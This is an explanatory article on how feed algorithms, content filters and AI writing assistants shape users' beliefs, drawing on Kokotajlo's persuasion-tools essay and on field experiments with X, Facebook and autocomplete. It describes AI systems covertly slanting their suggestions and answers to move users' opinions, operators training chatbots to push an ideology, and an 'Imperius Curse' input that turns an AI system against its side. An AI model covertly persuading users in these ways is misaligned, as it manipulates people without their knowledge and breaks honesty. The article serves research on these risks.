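# Can content filters and persuasion software shape what their users believe?

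## What content filters and persuasion amplifiers are, and where the worry began

A content filter is software that selects which messages reach a person, by hiding, removing or reordering them. Email spam folders and the order of posts on a social network both depend on content filters. A persuasion amplifier is software that increases a message's effect on its recipients, for instance by testing many wordings and keeping the one that works best. Both are ordinary commercial technology that most internet users encounter every day. The worry is that they could change people's beliefs without their noticing, and that a filter meant to protect readers could make the material it lets through more convincing.

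Critics of newspapers, radio and television raised similar fears much earlier. Unlike those media, software can treat each reader separately and adjust to how each one responds. Large language models, AI systems trained on text, can now classify, summarise, rewrite and generate it for very little money per message.

### One message, from writer to reader

Suppose Ana starts typing a post for a local group on a social network, objecting to her town's plan to close the high street to cars. Her phone suggests the next few words as she types, and she accepts some of them. When she finishes, a button appears for making the post friendlier. She presses it, and a language model rewrites the post without the sarcasm.

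She publishes that version. The network's recommender system, which predicts what each user will respond to and orders their feed accordingly, puts the post near the top for some neighbours and too far down for others to ever reach it. Another program checks the post for abuse and could hide it behind a warning. Ana's neighbour Ben never opens the thread. He reads his phone's two-sentence summary of forty comments, then asks a chatbot how closing a street affects the shops on it.

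Software has acted on Ana's opinion at six points: suggesting words, editing, ranking, hiding, summarising and explaining. Content filters do the ranking and hiding, which affect who sees her text but don't change it. Software that does the other four, changing her words or replacing them with new ones, is called a rewording system. The two categories overlap somewhat, because a summary that fits forty comments into two sentences also filters out most of what they say.

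The operator of each of these programs is the company, person or group that sets its goals and instructions. Ana chose to press the button, but the operator had already decided what "friendlier" would mean.

"Filter" and "rewording system" describe what a program does to a message, while "amplifier" describes a result: readers move further towards the message than they otherwise would. Wording, selection, timing and targeting can all produce that result. A ranking system that shows Ana's post to shopkeepers on the evening before the council votes may amplify it without changing its wording. An abuse filter that happens to remove the three best replies to the post may also amplify it, whatever its operator intended. One program can therefore be both a filter and an amplifier, and finding out whether it amplifies requires measuring its effect on readers, not just knowing its purpose.

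What to measure depends on how broadly one defines persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines it very broadly, to include capturing attention, shaping preferences and making some topics unpleasant to think about. Most experiments have a narrower focus and measure attitudes, which are people's settled leanings for or against something. Researchers usually record these by survey. Whether an influence is also manipulation is a separate, disputed question. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, decides it by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject.

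### Three things "inoculate" could mean

The phrase "inoculating persuasive content" is a trap, because it can describe three different operations.

"Inoculate" could mean planting the content. Gardeners once used the verb for grafting a bud into a tree, and by analogy a phone maker would inoculate Ben's summary by adding a sentence in favour of car-free streets that nobody in the thread had written. The better term is insertion, which means placing persuasive content in a feed, answer or summary when the user did not ask to be persuaded.

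It could also mean protecting the content from the reader's suspicion. People discount what looks like an advertisement or a rant. Ben may read a message less critically if software has taken out Ana's sarcasm, or if he trusts his filter to have already removed the rubbish. This is a form of amplification, so it doesn't need its own term.

Psychologists use "inoculation" to mean making someone's belief resistant to challenge by warning them and showing them a weakened opposing argument, roughly as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. Supporters of the closure might tell Ben that shopkeepers will soon quote him an alarming figure about lost trade, and show him what the figure leaves out. When he later sees the figure in Ana's post, he is more likely to dismiss it. The word is best kept for this process of strengthening a belief against its rivals, which can be done whether or not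 the belief is true.

### Kokotajlo's essay on persuasion tools

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo treated programs like these as a single class and asked whether they would improve faster than people's defences against them. He was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and later the lead author of *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of AI development. He labelled the essay speculation. It opens with a remark by Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, who imagined a system where anyone could enter a conclusion and a target audience and get back the arguments most likely to convince that audience.

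Kokotajlo named six types of tool. "Feeders" filter what people see. They include the recommendation algorithms behind news feeds and also search engines, which determine what people find when they look for information themselves. He thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news, which is a reason to worry about feeders even when every item in the feed is accurate. "Analyzers" are the methods campaigns and advertisers already use to shape and target their material, such as focus groups, demographic data and A/B tests, in which different people see different versions and the sender keeps the more effective one. The operator of a chatbot with millions of daily users could first tune it to keep them talking, then later retrain it to argue for a government or an ideology. A "coach" reads the conversation so far, along with whatever else the persuader knows about the other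 person, and advises the persuader on what to say next.

The remaining two types have less to do with feeds and messages. One is drugs that make people suggestible, though his only evidence for these was rumours. He called the other the "Imperius Curse", after the spell in the Harry Potter books. It is an input that makes an AI system change sides, and an attacker could find one by stealing a copy of the system and experimenting on it. He presumed that no such input would work on humans.

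The list omits rewording systems, which are now built into keyboards and email programs. One commenter on the essay came close to describing them. The commenter argued that Facebook's ranking algorithm was already a powerful tool for persuading people to stay on Facebook, and guessed that the company would add generated text to the feed, perhaps starting with news summaries. Another commenter said feeders are particularly unsettling because people who research a question through a search engine reach the conclusion themselves and so hold it more confidently, even if the engine selected the sources to lead them there.

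Kokotajlo expected the tools to gain on the defences mainly because persuasion technology improves with data and AI, and both were advancing fast. Some of his supporting reasons are weak. He observed that the balance between weapons and armour has shifted several times over the centuries, and that the printing press and radio had arguably each helped persuaders, but such shifts can also favour the defence. He also had the impression that public reasoning had got worse over the previous decade despite search engines and Wikipedia, but he offered no measurements.

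His reasons about learning are stronger. He suggested that many persuasive strategies are like complicated engines, which work only in exactly the right version. A human persuader never gets enough attempts to find that version, but software with records of millions of conversations might. In his invented example, a system flusters people of a certain type with a question about machine consciousness, sympathises, and drops the subject. A week later, half of them go along with an argument for machine rights, compared with 10% otherwise. Language models would also make it cheap to estimate a user's ideology, so an operator could train a system to change it. These systems could learn continuously from everyone, whereas earlier propagandists learned slowly from noisy signals, which gave the public time to recognise their methods. He added that cost and taboo might be holding such tools back for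 now, and that if so, a fall in cost could set off a rush to build them.

All of this, including the argument about fast learning, depends on how well the operator can tell whether a target has changed his or her mind. Unlike clicks, what somebody believes a week later is not easy to record.

Kokotajlo thought the tools could matter even if their effects were modest. He considered it a big deal if an analyzer helped an idea spread at a 10% higher rate, or if a coach made requests 30% more likely to succeed. Compounding supports his view of the analyzer, because an idea with a 10% advantage in each round of copying would have about 2.6 times as many copies after ten rounds as it would without the advantage.

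Kokotajlo's forecast was nevertheless modest. He expected progress to be slow and defences to improve too, resulting in "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". Collective epistemology means a society's ability to work out what is true. Even a small decline mattered to him because a society that reasons worse is worse at noticing every other problem, including the dangers of AI. He also expected ideological movements to use the tools on their own followers to strengthen them against rival ideologies, which he thought would probably lead to fewer and more powerful ideologies. When a commenter replied that the number might stay the same while each became "stickier", Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps stressed the wrong thing.

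He thought there was a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He doubted that he and his readers could do much to prevent the problem, since plenty of people were already warning about filter bubbles. He asked for somebody to look into it more thoroughly than he had.

### The objection that this is not about AI

In the most searching reply in the comments, one reader argued that the situation has little to do with AI. Some values, which the commenter called "attractive", spread more easily than others. The values that spread best after a new technology arrives will probably resemble those that spread best before it, so most of them are already common. Someone who tried to convert people to an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would lose to rivals promoting values that people find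 easier to adopt. The values that spread best may still not be good ones, but any change in how people argue raises that concern, including better education. The commenter granted that AI might bring an unusually sharp change, and that sharp changes call for caution.

Kokotajlo agreed that the issue was how ideas compete, but he disputed some of the steps in the argument. He wrote that ideas take time to adapt to new conditions, and that technology might change those conditions faster than ideas can adapt. He also argued that very few conflicts are truly zero-sum, so both sides may lose when each pushes people towards whatever spreads best. As for paperclips, he thought people would use persuasion tools on themselves to become more faithful to what they already believed, and that an effect of a few percentage points would matter. He thought the tools favour the ideologies of whoever controls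 the technology platforms.

The objection is weakest against that last point. Even if ideas have always competed, it matters whether a few operators can influence which ones win, and experiments can test whether they can.

### What Kokotajlo has said since

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which the problem grew much faster than the 2020 essay had suggested. By 2026 in the scenario, operators use their audience's reactions as a training signal for choosing and crafting content, and the internet has split into territories with separate censorship and propaganda. One prediction for 2024, quoted in the review *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*, describes a filter that becomes a persuader. Somebody adjusts a news feed to "nudge" people away from hate speech by rewarding the algorithm when users become less likely to write something worthy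 of censorship in the next 48 hours. An ordinary filter removes hateful posts after people write them, while this one chooses what people read to make them less likely to write such posts.

Much of the scenario came true, but this part largely did not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the rest of the forecast but lists the rise in AI-generated propaganda among the wrong predictions. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo wrote that he had become a bit less concerned about AI persuasion and was not sure why.

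He gave his fullest reassessment in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, which went through his predictions year by year. He said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, which had happened less than he had feared. He had usually explained this by saying that governments, companies and campaigns were slow to adopt the technology, but he was no longer sure of that explanation. He also suggested that technology companies had become less willing to steer political discussion. By the end he called himself "probably just wrong" about the subject overall.

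He was still very uncertain about the size of the effect. He told Collier that it might be negligible, or as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. A careful operator would avoid blatantly slanted answers and train in a very slight tilt, which nobody would find by reading the answers one at a time. He did not believe the companies were doing this, partly because no whistleblower had said so. It would also be technically hard, because the operator would have to measure whether each person was in fact being influenced and feed that back into training. The lack of such feedback also weakens his 2020 argument. He advised anyone trying to detect such a tilt to look less at what the model writes and more at "the effect on the human".

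### How to read the experiments

The standard way to measure an effect on humans is a randomised experiment. If Ben reads an angry feed and is angry about the street, the feed may have made him angry, or he may have picked it because he already was. To separate these possibilities, researchers assign people to different versions of the software at random. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in age, politics and temper, so if they differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the software must be the cause.

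The persuasive effect a study measures depends on what its comparison group received. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations in which AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Measuring the AI's whole effect would require a comparison with people who heard no argument. Tadepalli also finds no sign of comparable persuasion outside such studies.

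"Points" can mean percentage points or points on a rating scale. If 40% of the comparison group support the street closure and 44% of the group that saw a message do, the message has added 4 percentage points. The same result can be described as a 10% rise in support, which sounds larger. It also means the message persuaded 4 of every 60 people who were not yet in favour, or about 7%. In many studies, though, people rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and the points reported are the change in the average rating. An average rise of 5 might mean that everybody moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest stayed put.

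Since studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a 5-point effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. An effect of 0.02 would move the same person above about 51%. Neither the person nor their friends would notice that change, but across an electorate it could still decide a close vote.

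Detecting a small effect takes a large study. With that same spread and 100 people in each group, the margin of error around a difference is about 7 points either way, so a study could easily miss a true effect of 5 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. A finding of "no significant effect" may therefore mean that the effect is tiny or only that the study was too small to detect it, and readers can use the margin of error to tell which. A survey taken a minute after one message also doesn't measure how much of the change remains a month later or what a thousand similar messages would do.

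## Hiding and reordering posts: what field experiments found

Field experiments partly solve that last problem. For days or months, researchers change which posts people see on their own social media accounts, and in what order, then ask them about their opinions.

### How software ranks a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the best place to see how ranking works, because it has published much of its code. No major platform had published its formula for scoring posts before Twitter did in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*.

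Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the steps. When a user opens the app, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. The rest come from strangers whom the system links to the user through shared interests and connections. A simple model throws out the weaker candidates. A larger one then estimates, for each post that remains, the probability that this particular user will reply to it, repost it, like it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

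score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Other rules remove posts the user has already seen and insert advertisements. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the same sequence, except that the actions LinkedIn predicts include lingering on a post for longer than a set time.

Suppose Ana's network used X's weights. The model gives her post about the high street a 2% chance of a reply from Ben, a 1% chance of a repost and a 5% chance of a like, so it scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.025, or 0.305. Another neighbour's photograph of a heron has a 0.2% chance of a reply, a 5% chance of a repost and a 30% chance of a like. It scores 0.227, so Ben sees Ana's post first. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. With the other weights unchanged,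 Ana's post would drop to 0.135 and the heron to 0.21, and Ben would see the heron first. The order would change because the operator had decided to value replies less, even though the model's forecasts about Ben were the same.

A reply has the same weight in X's formula, 13.5, whether Ben writes to thank Ana or to insult her. This may be why researchers found that X's algorithm favours posts at odds with its users' values, as *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports. They suggested that people reply to posts they dislike and the system then shows them more of the same. Li and Gao instead treat a reply as a sign that somebody has stopped to think. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the reactions to posts linking to unreliable sites, against 46% for posts linking to reliable ones. When they simulated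 X's system, changing the weights did little to slow the unreliable posts and sometimes helped them spread. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did slow them. Both accounts could be right, since people write some replies in anger and others after thought.

The operator can also favour particular authors. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by four for users who followed them and by two for users who did not. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the finished feed and found that these boosts had been removed or no longer ran. The ranking model still took subscriber status as an input, but the release didn't include the model, so they couldn't tell whether that status helped subscribers. The release also had all 30 scoring weights set to zero, with the real values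 stored elsewhere. One component used X's language model, Grok, to label posts as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking, though they couldn't rule out that X's private code did. Outsiders who want to know whether a feed shifts its users' beliefs therefore have to measure the users, as Kokotajlo recommended.

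### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let its users choose between two feeds. The "For you" tab showed posts that X's algorithm had selected and ranked, including many from strangers. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used that choice to run an experiment without X's help.

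Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited active X users in the United States, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. At the end, 4,965 people answered a second survey. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, since it was the default, and the others had been using the chronological one. The team could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for people used to the chronological feed and switching it off for people used to the algorithmic one.

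Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved opinions to the right. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current political news, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to above about 55% of it. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm. The share without a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 33.4% in the chronological group and 40.9% in the algorithmic group.

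Switching it off had no detectable effect, with the same index moving by less than 0.02 standard deviations. A small sample can't explain this, because about 3,760 people took part in that half of the experiment, compared with about 1,200 in the other.

People's party identification didn't move in either direction, and neither did their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues point out that such loyalties are harder to shift in a few weeks than views about something in the news.

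The team argues that switching the algorithm on had an effect, and switching it off did not, because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. Political activists supplied 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one, and the share of posts with a conservative slant was about 15% in the first and 17% in the second. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. By the end, 11.7% of them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

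The new follows then changed the chronological feed too. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had spent the summer with the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had not. If Ben follows a campaigner against the street closure after finding her through the algorithmic feed, he will keep getting her posts after he switches back. Anyone who had used the algorithm for years before the experiment would already be following some accounts because of it, and would still be following them after turning it off.

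This explanation fits the evidence well, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The experiment didn't randomly assign people to follow campaigners, and the figures on following come from the roughly 560 chronological-feed users who shared their account names. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and keener on hard news than the others. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might explain both the choice of feed and the reaction to the algorithm.

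Switching the algorithm off showed users many more posts from news organisations and fewer from liberal activists, but their opinions didn't change. The algorithm's effect may have lasted after it was switched off, perhaps because the accounts users had kept following mattered more than everything else in the feed, or because opinions, once formed, don't need a steady supply of posts to sustain them.

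People's views did not shift in proportion to the change in what they saw. Among Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, yet their views hardly changed. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet they account for nearly all of the shift in opinion. The sample is too small for a firm comparison between the parties, but the pattern looks more like strengthening existing views than converting people to new ones. This resembles Kokotajlo's guess that persuasion tools would mostly make people more faithful to what they already believed.

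In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), an outside researcher said the result might differ today or in Europe, because 2023, when the experiment ran, was a politically charged year in the United States and X changes its algorithm constantly. X has since rebuilt its ranking system and changed its weights, and nobody can rerun the 2023 version on the public.

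### What the 2020 Meta studies can't rule out

Until Gauthier's experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. In one study they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. In others they removed reshared posts, or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. People on the chronological feed saw a different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

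A null result from switching off a feed algorithm is not evidence that the algorithm never had an effect. Some people took the first results, published in the summer of 2023, to show that the algorithms were harmless, but an AlgorithmWatch opinion piece, *Social media algorithms are harmless, or are they?*, objected that the research design had limitations. Gauthier and colleagues have since identified an important one. The chronological-feed study could only test switching the algorithm off. Its participants had already been using a ranked feed, so any effect on their habits and choice of accounts had happened before the study began. When Gauthier's team switched off the algorithm on X, they also got a null result, even though switching it on did change opinions.

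It isn't evidence that Meta's algorithm did have one. Facebook is built more around friends and family than X is, and the two companies' owners have had different aims. To settle the matter, researchers would have to switch the ranking on for Facebook users who had avoided it, and there are probably few of them.

Gauthier and colleagues find some indirect support for their explanation in studies where researchers paid people to leave Facebook. Leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking, so if the explanation is right, leaving should have a political effect even where a chronological feed has none. In 2018, people who left became less polarised. In 2020, leaving appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

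### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching people from one feed to another changes many things at once, such as the number of strangers and the amount of entertainment they see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only people's exposure to hostile political posts, to test whether those posts make people dislike the other party.

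The researchers asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that intercepted each feed before it was displayed and sent it to a language model. The model checked every political post for eight kinds of content, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. About a tenth of what participants normally saw met that standard. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the method overcame a seemingly insurmountable obstacle by letting researchers alter people's feeds without the platform's cooperation.

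The experiment took place in July and August 2024, before the US presidential election. The extension monitored feeds without changing them for three days. Over the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some users and inserted extra ones for others, while two control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Then everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

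People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The true effect in each case could be anything from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. But the two results came from separate groups of people and were similar in size and opposite in direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The colder feelings also followed a surprisingly small increase in exposure, about five extra hostile posts a day for the typical user in that group.

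In short surveys shown inside the feed as people scrolled, participants who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier. By the final survey, the difference in emotion had disappeared, but the difference in feelings towards the other party remained. When the researchers asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants had noticed nothing, and the others guessed at changes that nobody had made. This is some of the most direct evidence that a reordered feed can alter a political attitude without the user's knowledge, at least for a week and by a small amount.

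In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the largest test so far, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) examined whether the effect would persist over a longer period and on other platforms. They held a competition for ways of ranking a feed that might improve relations between political opponents, picked three of the entries and added two designs of their own. A browser extension then applied the five rankers to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their normal feeds for comparison.

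Two of the rankers reordered posts and comments. Both moved up material that showed curiosity, compassion or reasoning, and one also moved insults and outrage down. Two more replaced political posts. One used posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and the other used posts that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position. The last ranker added news stories from 95 reputable outlets across the political spectrum.

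On average, the five rankers reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings for the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, but that figure measures only the change in warmth towards the other party. In Stray's experiment, part of the 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own party, so they must have warmed to the other party by less than that.

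Both teams compare their results with the historical trend. American affective polarisation has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses roughly two and a half years of growth. This comparison is easy to misread because a small change looks bigger next to a slow trend. It doesn't mean that the participants went back to the politics of 2022.

There are other reasons for caution about Stray's result. The team had named ten main outcomes in advance, and only three changed. Even if no ranker had any effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Only two rankers reduced polarisation significantly on their own: the one that added news and the one that moved outrage down and constructive posts up. The other three leaned the same way, which is mildly reassuring. Survey responses also fell from 5,700 before the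 election to 3,739 in January, though the researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed. Stray's summary, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that the questions placed inside people's feeds showed no effects, whereas Piccardi had found his strongest effects there.

The rankers also made users' reported experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the ranker that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Users spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and, for reasons the team can't explain, a little more on X.

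### Why the results on polarisation differ

The Meta studies and Gauthier's experiment found no change in affective polarisation, while Piccardi and Stray both found some. Gauthier's and Stray's results are still compatible. When Gauthier's participants switched the algorithm on, their score for partisanship and polarisation changed by −0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.035 either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect as small as Stray's 0.027. The safest reading of the two together is that ordinary changes in ranking have very little effect on affective polarisation over a few months.

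Piccardi's effect is harder to reconcile with Gauthier's null. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of around 25 degrees, Piccardi's 2 degrees is about 0.08 standard deviations, which would have shown up in Gauthier's study. The most likely explanation is that the two teams changed different things. Piccardi removed nine-tenths of the posts most likely to make people hate the other party. A chronological feed leaves those posts in, so a user who follows angry people still sees their angry posts, in the order they wrote them. Stray gives the same reason for the contrast with the Meta studies, which tested chronological feeds, fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources, but did not target hostility itself.

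The participants and the timing may have mattered too. Piccardi admitted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, and studied them for a week in the middle of an election campaign. Gauthier's participants included independents and people who used X mainly for other things, in a year without a national election. Testing a short, concentrated change on people who care about politics, and surveying them the next day, is close to the best case for finding an effect.

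All of these experiments change the feeds of only a few thousand people, so the people who write the posts carry on as before, and the experiments can't measure how a wider change would affect what they write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that writers learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what there is to read. If Ana's sarcastic posts get forty replies and her polite ones get three, she may stop pressing the button that makes them friendlier. Stray expects the effect to be larger if a platform adopted one of his rankers for everyone, partly for this reason and partly because his extension couldn't reach people's phones. His expectation is plausible, but experiments on individual users can't confirm it.

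Opinions about parties and politicians also reveal little about factual beliefs. Stray found no improvement in people's knowledge of the news, even among those whose feeds he had filled with it. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an online experiment that did find an effect on beliefs. Jason Burton and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans for their beliefs on six topics, showed them feeds of three short posts, and asked again. They compared five ways of choosing the posts. The one most like a commercial feed, which picked posts that people with the same politics had approved of, left participants with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs. Participants also rated those feeds as more insightful. Because participants saw only three posts and were asked again immediately, the experiment was much further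 from real life than the field experiments, and it can't show whether the beliefs lasted. But it does suggest that users' satisfaction with a feed is a poor guide to how it affects them.

### Hiding toxic posts

The experiments so far mostly reordered or swapped posts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest kind of content filter, one that hides abusive material. They thought beforehand that it could either help or harm people's mental health.

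The researchers' browser extension filtered Facebook, X and Reddit using Perspective, a Google tool that estimates what share of human readers would call a piece of text rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. If the estimate was above a third, the extension hid the text. Hidden posts left no visible gap because the posts below moved up, but hidden comments on Facebook were replaced with the words "Deleted comment". The filter reduced toxic material from nearly 8% of what people saw to almost none.

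There were two kinds of control group. In one, the extension hid nothing. In the other, it hid about as many posts as the filter did but chose them at random. The second kind is especially useful because any filter makes a feed shorter and patchier, and if that alone upset people, random hiding would upset them too.

After six weeks, the 664 people in the main analysis answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression. Symptoms were 0.15 standard deviations higher among people with the filter than in the control groups, and the share with at least moderate symptoms of either condition was about 12 percentage points higher. Hiding posts at random had no significant effect, and the estimate was a slight decrease in symptoms. The difference between the filter and control groups remained in a smaller follow-up survey six weeks later. People with the filter were no more likely than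 people without it to say that social media had felt different lately.

The best clue to the cause is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. That estimate rests on only about a quarter of the participants, because the researchers added the questions partway through the study. Toxic posts often come from people the user knows or from the user's own political side. Among toxic political posts that clearly favoured a party, most favoured the user's own. A user who stops seeing these posts loses touch with what friends and allies are angry about. Consistent with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centres on topics more than on friends.

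Other experiments make the result look less secure. Stray's rankers, one of which also pushed toxic posts down, had no detectable effect on well-being in a far larger sample. Piccardi's participants felt less angry and less sad while they were seeing fewer hostile posts. The findings don't flatly contradict one another, because those teams moved most of the material down the feed, where a determined user could still find it, and Piccardi's experiment lasted only a week. But more than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled in the toxicity experiment are missing from its main analysis. The researchers found that dropping out was unrelated to which group people were in, which protects the comparison, but the remaining participants were a fairly small and self-selected set of desktop users. Because the effect is so surprising, another team needs to repeat the experiment.

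The filter made users feel worse, but it had little effect on their view of society. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had thought that people who stopped seeing abuse might come to believe that the world was kinder, so they asked users how often various kinds of discrimination occur and how much of a bonus payment other people had given to charity. The answers barely changed. The same surveys included questions on political attitudes, but the researchers have kept those answers for another paper, so this one does not report whether the filter changed anyone's politics.

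## Rewording messages: writing suggestions, edited posts and summaries

A feed that ranks Ana's post doesn't change her words. Other software suggests phrases while she is working out what to say, rewrites her finished post, and summarizes the discussion for Ben. Any of these steps could change what someone believes, possibly starting with Ana.

### Suggestions while people write

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, tested whether a writing tool can persuade the person who uses it. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word with the tab key or ignore it. Without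 telling participants, the researchers had instructed the model to explain to one group why social media is good for society, and to the other why it is bad.

Independent judges then labelled the sentences people had written. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Haste explains some of this, since the effect was greatest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the assistants also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences, and on average participants typed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

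Participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 35% of the unaided group said social media was good for society, against 45% of those with the favourable assistant. That is a persuasion rate of about 15% (10 of every 65 people not already convinced). The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, whereas switching on X's algorithm for seven weeks moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. The comparison overstates the writing assistant's relative influence, though, because Jakesch and colleagues asked their question within minutes and deliberately picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

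Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose views the suggestions supported, 10% called them unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views they opposed. More than half of the second group still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

The researchers didn't record participants' opinions before the writing task because they worried that people who stated an opinion first would feel committed to it. They asked only afterwards what participants had thought at the start, and by then the assistant had affected those answers too. The groups can still be compared because participants were randomly assigned, but the experiment can't show that any individual changed his or her mind.

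A larger follow-up, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and co-authored by Jakesch, filled the gap. *Science Advances* published it in March 2026, and Dolan (2026) describes it in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The study consisted of two experiments with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some had an AI assistant that favoured testing, and a third group read a list of the AI's arguments for testing before writing without help.

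On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than unaided writers. If answers on that scale have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the difference is a little under 0.4 standard deviations, well above what Jakesch found. People who only read the list moved less.

For the second experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people, then weeks later had each of them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestions leaned liberal on two of the topics and conservative on the other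 two, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, whatever their politics, while the opinions of unaided writers didn't change. About three-quarters of those with an assistant thought its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

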